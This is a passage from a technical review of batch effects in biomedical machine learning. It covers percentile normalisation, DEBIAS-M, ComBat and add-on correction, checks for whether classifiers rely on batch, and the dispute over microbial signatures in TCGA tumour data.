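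A species absent from most controls would produce many tied zeros, so the team replaces each zero with a random number smaller than any real measurement, which spreads the tied values evenly. Because the replacements are random, results near the significance threshold can change slightly when somebody repeats the analysis.

To test percentile normalisation, the team gradually replaced the controls in one colorectal study with controls from another. The number of bacteria that seemed to differ between patients and controls rose sharply in the uncorrected data. It rose less after correction with ComBat or limma, another method developed for gene expression, and did not rise with percentile normalisation. This result is partly guaranteed by the design of percentile normalisation, which gives the controls of every study the same even spread from 0 to 100.

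The better evidence comes from pooling two colorectal studies. After percentile normalisation, 39 groups of bacteria in the pooled data differed between patients and controls, including 18 that neither study had found alone. Standard methods that combine the studies' separate *p*-values found seven. But ComBat found 36 and limma found 37, so most of the gain came from pooling corrected data rather than from the choice of correction.

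These gains are in finding associations, and do not show that a classifier becomes more accurate in a new cohort. The method needs many controls in every batch and the same definition of a control in every study. A hospital would have to process samples from known healthy people before it could interpret a patient's result. In a validation study, those people should be separate from the ones whose diagnoses the classifier predicts, because otherwise the correction uses the diagnoses being predicted. If a study processed its patients and controls in different batches, the percentiles will contain the full batch effect.

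### DEBIAS-M

The method that Austin and colleagues developed, DEBIAS-M, tries to estimate the laboratory's distortion itself. For every species in every batch it learns one positive number, a correction factor, and multiplies the measured share by it. It then rescales the sample to add up to 100%:

corrected share of species j = (f<sub>j</sub> × measured share of j) / (sum of f × measured share over all species)

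In the earlier example, a factor of ¼ for species A and 1 for the others turns the patient's measured shares of 73%, 16% and 11% back into the true 40%, 36% and 24%. This correction leaves zeros as zeros, but some others turn them into nonzero values, as critics found when researchers applied one to microbial reads in tumours.

Nobody knows the true shares in real data, so DEBIAS-M searches for the factors that maximise

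fit to the known diagnoses − λ × (squared differences between the batches' average profiles)

The first term is high when a logistic regression on the corrected data, with the same weights in every batch, predicts the diagnoses correctly. The second penalises differences between the batches' average profiles, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term uses the held-out study's bacterial data, but neither term uses its diagnoses. A stricter version, in which Austin and colleagues fixed the classifier before estimating the factors for the held-out study, performed equally well.

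The method assumes that the batches would look similar on average without the distortion, and that true abundances relate to the diagnosis in the same way everywhere. The first assumption can fail even if no laboratory distorts its measurements. Suppose a species makes up 4% of the bacteria in patients and 1% in controls. Its average is 3.4% in a study where 80% of the participants are patients and 1.6% in one where 20% are. The penalty will pull these averages together and may remove some of the disease signal. The known diagnoses counteract this in the training studies, but none are available for the held-out study. Real differences between countries cause the same problem.

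Austin and colleagues compared DEBIAS-M with three other corrections by leaving out one study at a time. The table gives median AUCs for the two gut datasets and for a set of cervical samples, where the task was to recognise precancerous changes.

| Condition | No correction | ComBat | ConQuR | voom-SNM | DEBIAS-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
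| Cervical precancer | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The gains are large, but the baseline was weak because it used logistic regression without regularisation on data covering hundreds of species. For colorectal cancer, DEBIAS-M's 0.76 is still below the 0.81 and 0.85 that other teams reached in larger collections of cohorts. Its benefit could be smaller for a stronger classifier, although the gain persisted with a random forest in the cervical data, where the median AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.65.

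The factors seem to partly reflect laboratory work. When the team randomly split a held-out HIV study in half and estimated the factors from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.59. The extraction kit accounted for 43% of the variation in the factors between studies, the region of the 16S gene for 27%, and the type of sample, such as stool or a rectal swab, for 14%. However, kits and populations overlap, because research teams in the same country may prefer the same kit. With one brand of kit, the factors also differed between bacteria with different types of cell wall, which a difference in diet would not obviously explain.

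The team also reanalyzed a study of melanoma patients, which had reported that gut bacteria predict response to immunotherapy poorly across cohorts. DEBIAS-M improved the predictions in every cohort, but only slightly in most.

DEBIAS-M estimates its correction factors for each batch from many samples, so a new hospital could not use it on its first patient. In simulations, it recovered the true abundances better when batches had more than 24 samples. The batch should also have a similar mix of people to the training cohorts, or the method will treat differences between the groups as laboratory bias.

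## Tests for whether a classifier relies on batch

Researchers with only one dataset cannot test a classifier on other studies, but they can learn a good deal about whether it relies on batch from their batch records and the classifier's predictions. The main error is to conclude that a classifier uses batch because another model can predict batch from the same data, since the classifier may ignore even a strong batch signature.

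In the earlier example of 200 samples, one batch has 80 cases and 20 controls, and the other has the reverse. Suppose the measurements identify the batch perfectly, and two classifiers each have an AUC of 0.80 on the pooled data. One has learned only batch. The other uses the expression of a single gene, chosen in advance, which the disease raises and batch does not affect. The table lists the checks in order of increasing effort, with the result each classifier would get.

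| Check | Extra work | Batch-only classifier | Disease-gene classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the diagnosis from batch records | A simple model without molecular data | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.80 |
| Measure the AUC inside each batch | None, reuses predictions | AUC 0.50 | AUC 0.80 |
| Compare scores between batches within a class | None, reuses predictions | Complete separation | No difference |
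| Predict the batch from all features within a class | One new model | AUC 1.00 | AUC 1.00 |
| Hold out whole batches | A few new models | AUC 0.50 | AUC 0.80 |
| Retrain on labels shuffled within batches | Hundreds of new models | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.61 |
| Measure the same samples in both batches | New laboratory work | Diagnosis changes | Diagnosis stays the same |

Neither predicting the diagnosis from batch records nor predicting the batch from the features can show which classifier uses batch, because each check gives the same result for both classifiers.

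### Predicting the diagnosis from batch records

An analyst can train a simple model to predict diagnosis from the hospital, plate, processing date and tube type, without molecular data. Its cross-validated AUC estimates how much a classifier could gain by recognising the recorded batches. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that the recorded variables offer little shortcut. In the Freenome colorectal cancer study, the institution alone gave an AUC of 0.87. Cross-validation matters because a model can memorise the diagnoses in many small batches without learning anything that helps on other samples.

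The check cannot detect a shortcut based on a variable that nobody recorded, such as how many hours a blood tube stood before processing. A high AUC shows only that the classifier could have used batch.

### AUC inside each batch

The batch-only classifier gives everyone in a batch the same score, so all of its apparent skill comes from comparing people in different batches.

The analyst can remove those comparisons by calculating the AUC on held-out samples separately in each batch and averaging the results, giving more weight to batches with more case-control pairs. A pooled AUC well above this average suggests that differences between batches contribute to the score. The average can be imprecise. With 80 samples of one class and 20 of the other in each batch, a useless classifier would typically score between 0.40 and 0.60.

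When batch and class are completely confounded, no batch contains both cases and controls, so AUC within batches can't be computed. The check can also miss smaller batches inside larger ones. For example, a classifier may do well within a hospital because that hospital put its cases and controls on different plates. AUC can also be lower within batches even if the classifier doesn't rely on batch, for instance if each hospital's patients are more alike, and so harder to rank, than the patients of all the hospitals together.

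### Score differences within a class

If a classifier responds only to the disease, equally ill cases should get similar scores whichever batch they come from, and so should controls. In *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, Spisak (2021) developed two tests based on this idea. Both use existing predictions, so they don't require retraining the classifier.

The partial confounder test measures the share of variation in the classifier's scores that batch explains. It then repeatedly shuffles the batch labels, preserving their association with the diagnosis, and measures that share again each time. In a simple version for categorical data, the analyst shuffles batch labels separately among cases and among controls. If the real share is larger than nearly all the shares from shuffled labels, the scores depend on batch in a way that the diagnosis does not explain.

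The full confounder test shuffles the diagnoses instead, while preserving their association with batch. A significant result means batch alone cannot account for the classifier's performance. The batch-only classifier would give a significant result on the partial test but not on the full test.

In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 samples, the partial test had at least a 94% chance of detecting a confounder that accounted for about 4% of the variation in predictions. With 100 samples, the confounder had to account for about 12% of the variation for the test to detect it in most simulations. A non-significant result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that a classifier does not rely on batch.

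Spisak also applied the tests to a model that predicted autism from brain scans taken at several imaging centres (AUC 0.71). Centre explained only 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in the predictions, more than diagnosis did (12.6%). So batch can influence the scores considerably even when it is only weakly associated with diagnosis. The full test was significant, indicating that the model had learned something besides centre.

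The tests can also show whether a correction has worked. Spisak describes ComBat as effective against the centre effect in these scans, but the partial test was still significant afterwards (*p* = 0.009). Correcting for head movement backfired, raising the share of variation in predictions explained by movement from 11% to 36%, and the full test was no longer significant (*p* = 0.1).

A score difference between batches within a class does not prove that the classifier learned a shortcut. One hospital may treat sicker patients, or its equipment may raise the readings of a true disease gene. In the second case, the AUC within each batch would stay high, which is a good reason to do both checks.

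### Institutions among the highest scores

In *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) used a related test on only the most confident predictions, the 10% of held-out patients with the highest scores. They measured how strongly membership of this group was associated with institution using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. They calculated V within each cancer type, added up the results and compared the total with 1,000 random shuffles that allowed for how common the label was at each institution.

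That allowance is necessary because an institution with more cases should supply more of the high scores. In the 200-sample example, all of the top 20 scores from the batch-only classifier would come from the first batch, compared with about 14 after shuffling within each class.

The institution results all come from microscope images of TCGA tumours, which the team analysed with five pretrained image networks. With all five networks, high scores were concentrated in particular institutions for predictions of age (*p* ≤ 0.002) and number of mutations (*p* ≤ 0.012). For predictions of mutations in the gene TP53, this was true of four networks (*p* ≤ 0.04) but not the fifth (*p* = 0.20). A classifier using RNA or protein data might behave differently.

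The evidence for age and mutation number is also weaker than it looks from the *p*-values, because the team split both at the median. If one hospital's older patients are much older than another's, a good classifier should give the first hospital's patients the highest scores, but the shuffles treat everyone above the median alike. TP53 status avoids this problem because it is a yes-or-no label, and the results for it were the weakest.

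Steiner and colleagues also measured the AUC within source site codes. The AUC for mutation number fell from 0.84–0.88 to 0.60–0.69. Each code covered only one cancer type, so much of the drop may come from losing easy comparisons between cancer types.

Their wider framework, DECAT, checks for confounding without batch records by testing whether predictions stay stable when the mix of patients changes. In TCGA, it flagged confounding by cancer type, again in predictions from images. They used RNA data to train some of the models and to run control tasks. In simulations, DECAT detected only 4–5% of confounded predictions when the mix of patients changed in a way unrelated to the confounder.

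### Recognising a batch without using it

To test whether the data contain a batch signature, the analyst trains a model to predict the batch from the features, first using only controls and then only cases. Mixing the classes would give a misleading answer because, in the 200-sample example, a gene that identified the disease perfectly would also predict the batch correctly for 80% of the samples, even if processing left no trace in the data.

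A simpler test measures how much of the variation in the features batch explains. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) did this for the microbiomes of 165 patients recruited at five sites. Site explained 9.4% of the variation, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. Response to treatment explained 0.66%, compared with 0.61% by chance. Classifiers trained to predict response had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.65, none significantly better than chance. The site signature suggests a risk for future classifiers, but it isn't evidence that these ones used it, because they had no established accuracy to explain.

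For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted measurements, the distinction is easy to state exactly. If batch shifts feature j by δ<sub>j</sub> and the classifier gives that feature the weight w<sub>j</sub>, then for samples of the same class

average score difference between batches = sum of w<sub>j</sub> × δ<sub>j</sub> over all features

A batch can be recognised from the data if its shifts in gene measurements are large enough compared with ordinary variation, but it affects a linear classifier's scores only if those shifts, multiplied by the classifier's weights, don't add up to zero. Suppose gene A has a weight of 1 and no batch shift, while gene B has a weight of 0 and a shift of 3 standard deviations. Gene B is enough to identify the batch of 93% of the samples, but the batch shift doesn't change the scores.

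By contrast, the earlier rule that adds up 100 slightly shifted genes has a score difference of 3 standard deviations. An analyst can estimate the shifts from the controls alone and put them into the formula. For a nonlinear classifier, the analyst can instead add the estimated shifts to each sample's measurements and see how much the scores change.

### An audit of single-cell data

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) found that how well a model can recognise a batch is a poor guide to how much harm the batch does. The audit used Tabula Sapiens, a collection of gene expression measurements from individual cells of many human tissues. Kendiukhov trained classifiers to identify the donor and the measurement method from features built from pairs of genes, then recalculated the pairs' scores after balancing the donors.

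| Result | Lung | Immune tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 4 | 21 |
| AUC for identifying the donor | 0.94–0.96 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Correlation of pair scores before and after balancing | 0.997 | 0.929 |
| Gene pairs flagged as unreliable | 10.1% | 54.6% |

The measurement method was even easier to identify than the donor, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99. Donors were easier to identify in the lung data than in the immune data, but balancing them barely changed the lung scores, whereas 17.1% of the immune scores changed sign. Kendiukhov attributes this difference to the lung data being better balanced. The two donor AUCs are not strictly comparable because one task was to tell 4 donors apart and the other 21.

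The audit tested correlations between genes, not a disease classifier or the outputs of the two foundation models (large networks pretrained on millions of cells) that the paper is mainly about.

Another experiment in the paper directly tests whether a model uses the information it holds. Kendiukhov ranked 324 components of the foundation model Geneformer by how well they matched known relationships between regulatory genes and their targets. Switching off the 50 best matches hardly changed how well the model's internal gene links predicted the effects of silencing a gene (an AUC of 0.701, compared with 0.704 before). Switching off 20 random components lowered the AUC to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. The best-matching components held information about gene regulation, but the predictions did not depend on them. The model may still have used that information, because other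 components may have held copies of it. A test for reliance on batch would have the same problem if it deleted only some of the genes affected by batch.

### Random and grouped splits

Comparing random with grouped cross-validation takes more computation because the analyst has to retrain the classifier and repeat every feature selection step. Smaller training sets may explain part of the drop in AUC under grouped cross-validation, as they may in the TCGA and cell-free DNA studies, so a fair comparison uses random splits with training sets of the same size.

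Grouping samples by batch is only as reliable as the batch records. Chowdhury and Kamal treated each TCGA sample without a source site code as its own group, which was reasonable but could leave samples from the same unrecorded hospital in both the training and test sets. With only two or three batches, the result also depends heavily on which batch is in the test set.

### Shuffling labels within batches

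In a restricted permutation, the analyst shuffles the diagnoses separately within each batch, retrains the classifier, measures its AUC on the shuffled labels, and repeats this hundreds of times. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) explains that this preserves batch's association with both the labels and the features. Comparing the real AUC with the shuffled ones therefore tests whether the classifier has learned anything about the disease beyond what batch provides. For the batch-only classifier, the shuffled AUCs centre on 0.80, the same as its real AUC, so there is no evidence that it has.

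Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, went further and used the average shuffled AUC to measure how much of the confounder a classifier had learned. They tested classifiers that detected Parkinson's disease from phone sensors while people walked. The patients were older than the controls and more often female. The AUC was above 0.81, but shuffling within groups of the same age and sex still gave about 0.7. The team estimated that the AUC without confounding would be about 0.66, using the formula

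unconfounded AUC = 0.5 + (real AUC − average restricted AUC) × (SD of ordinary shuffles / SD of restricted shuffles)

Ordinary shuffles ignore the confounder. In a subset matched for age and sex, results from the restricted shuffles centred on 0.5, as expected. Weighting the samples to balance age and sex reduced the confounding but did not remove it.

*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) bases the measure on the premise that restricted and ordinary shuffles should give the same AUCs if the classifier has not learned the confounder. The disease-gene classifier in the table is a counterexample. Batch does not affect its gene, which is higher on average in the first batch only because that batch has more cases. After shuffling within batches, 68 of the 100 samples labelled as cases are true cases, compared with 32 of the 100 labelled as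 controls, so the gene still predicts the shuffled labels with an AUC of 0.61. Part of the 0.7 in the Parkinson's data could have arisen in the same way.

Shuffling also weakens the disease signal, so the algorithm may use batch genes during retraining that the original classifier ignored. A high average AUC after restricted shuffling therefore suggests that the algorithm can learn batch, but the score tests give better evidence about whether the finished classifier relies on it.

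The groups must also be fine enough to capture the confounding. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffled within only two age groups, they detected much less confounding than when they used four. Shuffling within hospitals could similarly miss a shortcut based on plates.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a measurement in which a sound classifier should find no disease signal. The easiest kind to run uses features that the disease should not affect, such as the signals below the calibrated range in the ovarian cancer spectra. If a model trained only on such features has an AUC well above 0.5, cases and controls differ in something other than the disease. This does not show that the main classifier used the difference, and it can be hard to find features that the disease certainly does not affect.

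Blanks are tubes that go through the laboratory steps without any patient material. If a model can distinguish the blanks on the cases' plates from those on the controls' plates, the difference must come from the laboratory. Blanks cannot reveal differences that arose at the clinic, and a classifier's score for a blank may mean little because a blank is unlike any real sample.

Technical replicates, which are portions of the same sample measured in different batches, provide the most direct evidence of whether a classifier relies on batch. The patient and the disease are the same, so a consistent change in score between batches must come from processing. A classifier that relies only on batch would call a sample a case in one batch and a control in the other. But replicates only test the processing steps that differ between them. Two portions of one stored blood sample, for example, share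 the same tube and wait at the clinic, so comparing them can't show whether the classifier relies on differences in either.

Replicates from the same person should stay in the same cross-validation fold, or the classifier may recognise the person. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) describes a permutation test for detecting this problem in datasets with several records per person.

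### What bioLeak automates

bioLeak, Korkmaz's software package, can keep batches or studies together in cross-validation and repeat the preprocessing within each training set. Its audit then shuffles the labels, tests for associations with batch, searches for features that reveal the diagnosis and looks for near-duplicate samples. It can write the results to a report.

The audit can miss a batch shortcut in several ways. Its main permutation test compares the real AUC with AUCs from labels shuffled across the whole dataset. The batch-only classifier would pass as having real signal, because its AUC is 0.80 and the shuffled labels give about 0.50. The feature search flags a single feature only if its AUC is at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. A gene that differs by 0.18 standard deviations between cases and controls has an AUC of 0.55, so the search would miss every gene in a signature made up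 of such small shifts. A joint search over many features is more sensitive, but it also responds to real disease signal.

The paper describes the batch test inconsistently, as comparing batch with cross-validation fold in one place and with diagnosis in another. The difference matters because a weak association between batch and fold is no evidence that the classifier ignores batch. In the ovarian cancer analysis, the association between study and fold was perfect when whole studies were held out and very weak (0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1) with random splits, where a classifier can score well by using study as a shortcut.

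Korkmaz also simulated datasets with no real signal, in which batch was associated with the diagnosis and one added feature was the average outcome in each batch. With 500 samples, the permutation test detected a problem in 98% of the datasets when folds kept each person's samples together, but in only 2% when they kept each batch together. The added feature has the same value for everyone in a single held-out batch, so it cannot raise the AUC there, and the low detection rate partly reflects this fairer score. But a final classifier trained on all the data could still rely on the feature, and the audit would not flag it.

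bioLeak can also test whether two analyses differ in AUC, but only if both use the same folds. It therefore gives no formal test of the difference between random and grouped splits.

### A procedure for one dataset

An analyst with one dataset and its metadata can proceed as follows.

1. Tabulate the diagnosis against hospital, plate, date, tube type and any other recorded handling variable. If one of them determines the diagnosis completely, collect new samples, because further analysis cannot separate the two.
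2. Predict the diagnosis from these variables alone, in cross-validation.
3. Calculate the classifier's AUC inside each batch from its held-out predictions, with a confidence interval.
4. Compare the scores between batches, separately for cases and controls, and test the difference by shuffling batch labels within each class.
5. Retrain with whole batches held out, and compare the result with random splits that use the same amount of training data.
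6. If stored samples remain, measure some of them again in another batch and compare the scores.

If the AUC is near 0.5 both within batches and in held-out batches, the pooled AUC is no evidence of a disease signal. If both are lower than the pooled AUC but still clearly above 0.5, the analyst should report them instead of the pooled AUC. If both stay close to the pooled AUC but the classifier's scores differ between batches, the classifier may rank patients well but still need a new cut-off in each laboratory.

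## Batch correction before training

Batch correction before training is meant to stop a classifier from using batch differences. Many methods exist, most of them developed for comparing groups of samples. Prediction is harder because the correction must also work on a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown. Correction can also remove disease signal or leak samples' diagnoses into the corrected data.

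### ComBat's shift and scale

ComBat assumes that a batch changes each gene in two ways. It adds a constant to the readings, and it stretches or compresses their spread. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction*, write the model as

Y<sub>ijg</sub> = α<sub>g</sub> + Xβ<sub>g</sub> + γ<sub>ig</sub> + δ<sub>ig</sub>ε<sub>ijg</sub>

Y<sub>ijg</sub> is the reading for gene g in sample j of batch i. The gene's usual level is α, and Xβ is the effect of known characteristics such as the diagnosis. The batch contributes the shift γ and the scale δ, and ε is the remaining variation between samples. After estimating these quantities, the method removes the two batch terms:

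corrected value = (Y − α − Xβ − γ) / δ + α + Xβ

Suppose a gene's usual reading is 8, and its readings in one batch are 1.5 too high with twice the normal spread. If we leave out Xβ, a reading of 10.5 becomes (10.5 − 8 − 1.5) / 2 + 8 = 8.5. A single gene's shift is hard to estimate from a small batch, so ComBat pulls each estimate towards the typical shift of all genes in that batch.

Leaving out Xβ is safe if every batch has the same mix of cases and controls. Otherwise, part of the difference between batch averages comes from the disease, and the correction removes that too. In the earlier example with 80 cases and 20 controls in one batch and the reverse in the other, suppose the disease raises a gene's level by 1 unit. Setting the two batch averages equal shrinks the average difference between cases and controls to 0.64. Including the diagnosis in Xβ prevents this, but only for samples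 whose diagnosis is known.

### RUV-III and pseudo-replicates

RUV-III uses the differences between technical replicates to find the patterns that processing leaves across the genes. It then uses negative control genes, which should not respond to the biology of interest, to estimate how strongly each sample shows these patterns, and subtracts the patterns from the data.

Most large collections have too few replicates spread across their batches, so Molania and colleagues construct artificial ones. They average small groups of samples that share a tumour subtype and a batch, and call each average a pseudo-sample. Pseudo-samples of the same subtype from different batches then serve as replicates of one another. Pseudo-samples can also represent tumours with many or few cancer cells, which allows the method to remove differences in tumour purity. Real replicates can't be used this way because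 they come from the same piece of tumour.

In TCGA's rectal cancer data, the method reduced plate effects and separated the known molecular subtypes more clearly than the standard normalisations. Molania and colleagues used subtypes both to build the pseudo-samples and to judge the result, which favours their method. But the data with standard normalisation showed similar subtype clusters when they analysed each time period separately, so the correction probably did not create the clusters. Anyone training a classifier to predict those subtypes would have to build the pseudo-samples from the training set alone.

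### Correcting a sample with an unknown label

A researcher comparing two groups has all the samples and labels from the start, but a classifier has to stay fixed while new samples arrive. If the analyst corrected old and new samples together for batch effects, each new patient would change the training data and therefore the classifier. Correcting the whole dataset before splitting it is the equivalent mistake in cross-validation.

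Add-on correction avoids this. The analyst corrects only the training data, trains the classifier, and later adjusts new samples to match the training data without changing the training data or the classifier. Hornung, Causeur and colleagues (2016) distinguish two forms in *Improving cross-study prediction through addon batch effect adjustment and addon normalization*.

Add-on normalisation can be applied to a single new sample. In add-on quantile normalisation, the analyst averages the lowest values across the training samples, then the second-lowest values, and so on, and stores these averages. The analyst then replaces each reading in the new sample with the stored average of the same rank. If the averages are 2, 5 and 9 and the new sample has readings of 7, 3 and 4 for genes A, B and C, then B becomes 2, C becomes 5 and A becomes 9. The method needs no information about the new sample's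 batch, but it cannot undo a batch effect that changes how the genes rank within a sample.

Add-on batch adjustment, such as the add-on version of ComBat, estimates how much each gene's measurements shift in the new batch. A hospital whose laboratory is not in the training set must collect a group of samples before it can correct any of them, because that laboratory's shifts cannot be estimated from the training data.

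Frozen surrogate variable analysis (frozen SVA), published by Parker and colleagues in 2014, is designed to work without such a group. Ordinary surrogate variable analysis searches the training data for hidden patterns of variation that the diagnosis does not explain. The frozen version keeps those patterns fixed, estimates how strongly each new sample shows them, and removes them. It can only remove patterns that also occurred in the training data, so it depends on the new samples being similar to the training samples.

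### Add-on correction in 34 studies

Hornung and colleagues compared these methods on 34 gene expression datasets from the same type of microarray. They trained classifiers on each dataset to predict the patient's sex and tested them on the other 33. Predicting sex has no clinical use, but sex is clearly defined and available in many studies. It is also easy to predict from gene expression, so cross-validation gives error rates near zero, but errors were much more common when classifiers were tested on other studies.

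Add-on normalisation improved many results and worsened none. Add-on batch adjustment usually helped more if the test set was large enough. With 20 test samples it worked about as well as with larger sets, but with five it often made results slightly worse. Using both was no better than batch adjustment alone.

The most successful adjustments were simple: ComBat, centring each gene within each dataset, and two methods that divide each gene by its average. Neither version of frozen SVA improved performance in any setting, and both often made it worse. The same was true of FAbatch, a more complex method. Three of the four authors had developed FAbatch, which makes this finding more credible. A 2025 comparison for cell-free DNA, described earlier, likewise found that matching each feature's average and spread did about as well as optimal transport.

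The benefit also depended on the classifier. Boosting, which builds a model in many small steps, predicted sex almost perfectly across studies without any correction, so correction could do little except make it worse. Hornung and colleagues suggest that stopping the steps early lets the model learn the strong patterns common to all studies without learning those peculiar to one. That explanation may not apply to diseases with a weak signal.

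Random forests did not benefit either, because five training datasets had unequal numbers of men and women. Suppose a gene's measured value is 10 in women and 0 in men, and women make up 80% of the training data, so the average is 8. In a test study with 20% women, the average is 2, so the correction adds 6 to every value. Men now have a value of 6 and women 16, and a classifier with a cut-off of 5 labels everyone a woman. Hornung and colleagues saw nearly this result with ComBat. When they excluded the unbalanced training sets, correction helped random forests considerably.

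This weakness matters for diagnostic tests because the share of cases among a hospital's patients rarely matches the share in a case-control study. A screening clinic may have one case among 200 people, while half the training samples came from cases.

### Tissue of origin in two outside collections

Van, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of RNA-Seq data preprocessing pipelines*, found that the same kind of preprocessing can improve classification on one outside dataset and worsen it on another. They trained support vector machines on 6,295 TCGA samples to recognise 14 tissues of origin, and tested each of 16 combinations of normalisation, batch correction and scaling on two outside datasets.

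| Test collection | Samples | Source | Effect on the weighted F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTEx | 3,340 | One project, healthy tissue only | Batch correction improved it |
| ICGC/GEO | 876 | Several studies, mostly cancers | Preprocessing worsened it |

The F1 score for a tissue combines the share of that tissue's samples that the classifier correctly identifies with the share of the classifier's calls for that tissue that are correct. The weighted F1 score averages these scores across tissues, weighting each tissue by its number of samples.

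Two differences between the collections could explain the opposite results. GTEx is one project, so a single correction may suit it, while each study in ICGC/GEO has its own batch effect. The mix of tissues also differs. Liver and pancreas make up 79% of the ICGC/GEO samples but 7% of the training set, so matching the averages could shift the samples in the wrong direction, as it did in the studies of sex.

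In the training data, one TCGA sequencing centre, in British Columbia, had processed only the stomach and oesophageal samples, and another had processed everything else. Removing the difference between the centres therefore risks removing whatever distinguishes those two organs from the rest.

### How a correction can write the label into the data

Including the diagnosis in Xβ keeps batch correction from removing real disease differences, but it can also create false ones if the batches are unbalanced. For example, the twelve samples in the next table come from two batches with no batch effect. The gene is unrelated to the disease, and its measured value is 10 in every sample except one control, where it is 8 by chance.

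| Samples | Number | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, cases | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Batch 1, control | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Batch 2, case | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Batch 2, controls | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of all cases | 6 | 10.00 | 10.83 |
| Average of all controls | 6 | 9.67 | 9.83 |

The correction first estimates the disease effect by comparing cases with controls within each batch. Cases are 2 units higher in batch 1 and equal in batch 2, so the estimate is 1. With an effect of that size, batch 1 should have the higher average because it has more cases, but its average is slightly lower. The correction therefore treats batch 1 as reading 1 unit too low and raises all its samples by that amount. Because of one stray reading, five of the six cases are now higher than every control. Centring the batches without the labels would have raised batch 1 by only 0.33.

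Nygaard and colleagues calculate how far this misleads an ordinary significance test. The information in a batch with n<sub>A</sub> cases and n<sub>B</sub> controls is

ν = 1 / (1/n<sub>A</sub> + 1/n<sub>B</sub>)

Each batch here provides 0.83, or 1.67 in total. A test that ignores batches treats the data as six cases against six controls, which would provide 3, so the true variance of the group difference is 1.8 times the value the test uses. In large studies with the same proportions, a test meant to pass 5% of unrelated genes would pass about 14%, and one meant to pass 1 in 1,000 would pass about 14 in 1,000. Collecting more samples in the same proportions does not help, because the ratio depends only on the balance. ComBat reduces the effect by pulling each gene's estimated batch shift towards the typical shift, but the problem remains if batches really do change different genes by different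 amounts.

Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a study that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which the treatments were unevenly distributed across 17 microarray chips. When they corrected for chip using ComBat, with settings to preserve treatment differences, 2,011 genes differed significantly between the drugs. When they instead included chip as a term in the statistical test, 11 genes did. Some of the lost genes may be real, since such an unbalanced design leaves little power to detect them. But ComBat followed by a standard test also gave too many small *p*-values when they replaced the data with random numbers.

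Li and colleagues trace the false confidence to correlations between corrected samples, because correction makes each sample's value depend on the others in its batch. They propose estimating these correlations and including them in the test. This fixes tests of single genes, but most classifiers treat samples as independent. A classifier can combine thousands of small shifts that follow the batches and therefore largely follow the diagnosis. Held-out samples show the same shifts if the analyst used their labels in the correction, which is one reason cross-validation after correction can be too optimistic.

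### Microbes in tumour sequences

The largest dispute about batch correction and classification concerns bacteria and viruses in tumours. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020) searched TCGA's sequencing data from 33 cancer types for microbial DNA and RNA. It reported microbial signatures for most major cancer types, in both blood and tumours. It also reported that microbial fragments in plasma could distinguish 69 healthy people from 100 patients with prostate, lung or skin cancer.

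The team compared sequencing reads that had not matched the human genome with nearly 60,000 microbial genomes. It then applied Voom-SNM, which puts the counts on a logarithmic scale and removes variation linked to technical variables such as the sequencing centre and hospital. Classifiers trained on the corrected data were between 95% and 100% accurate for most cancer types, according to *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023). Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious because many of the classifiers relied on microbes known only from plants, oceans or extreme environments.

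Gihawi and colleagues argue first that most of the reads labelled as bacterial were human. The original search left between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads in the average sample. Many draft bacterial genomes contain mislabelled stretches of human DNA, and the database used in that search did not include the human genome as an alternative match. Gihawi and colleagues filtered the reads again and used a database of complete bacterial genomes plus the human genome. The table gives their results for 156 bladder samples.

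| Genus | Average reads per sample, original | Average reads per sample, recount |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

They also tested the explanation directly in one bladder tumour. About 1.4 million read pairs matched a database containing only *Streptococcus* genomes, and 98.1% of these also matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database cut the number of *Streptococcus* matches to 10,792.

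They also object to the normalisation. *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, was the most important feature for recognising adrenal cancer, although no adrenal sample contained any reads from it. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal samples had the same value for it, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Gihawi and colleagues selected 66 microbial genera and 12,803 tumours in which every original count was zero, then ran Poore and colleagues' code on the normalised values for the same entries. Although the classifiers had no reads from these genera to use, they had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90 across 32 cancer types. Fourteen were at least as good as the published ones.

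### The defence by sequencing centre

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) replied for the original team in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that they had never given Voom-SNM the cancer types. To test whether it had created the signal anyway, they split the data by sequencing centre and, within each of seven centres, trained separate classifiers on raw and normalised counts. The AUCs were equivalent in every comparison, and the two sets of classifiers relied on similar genera. ConQuR, a correction designed for microbiome data, gave similar results.

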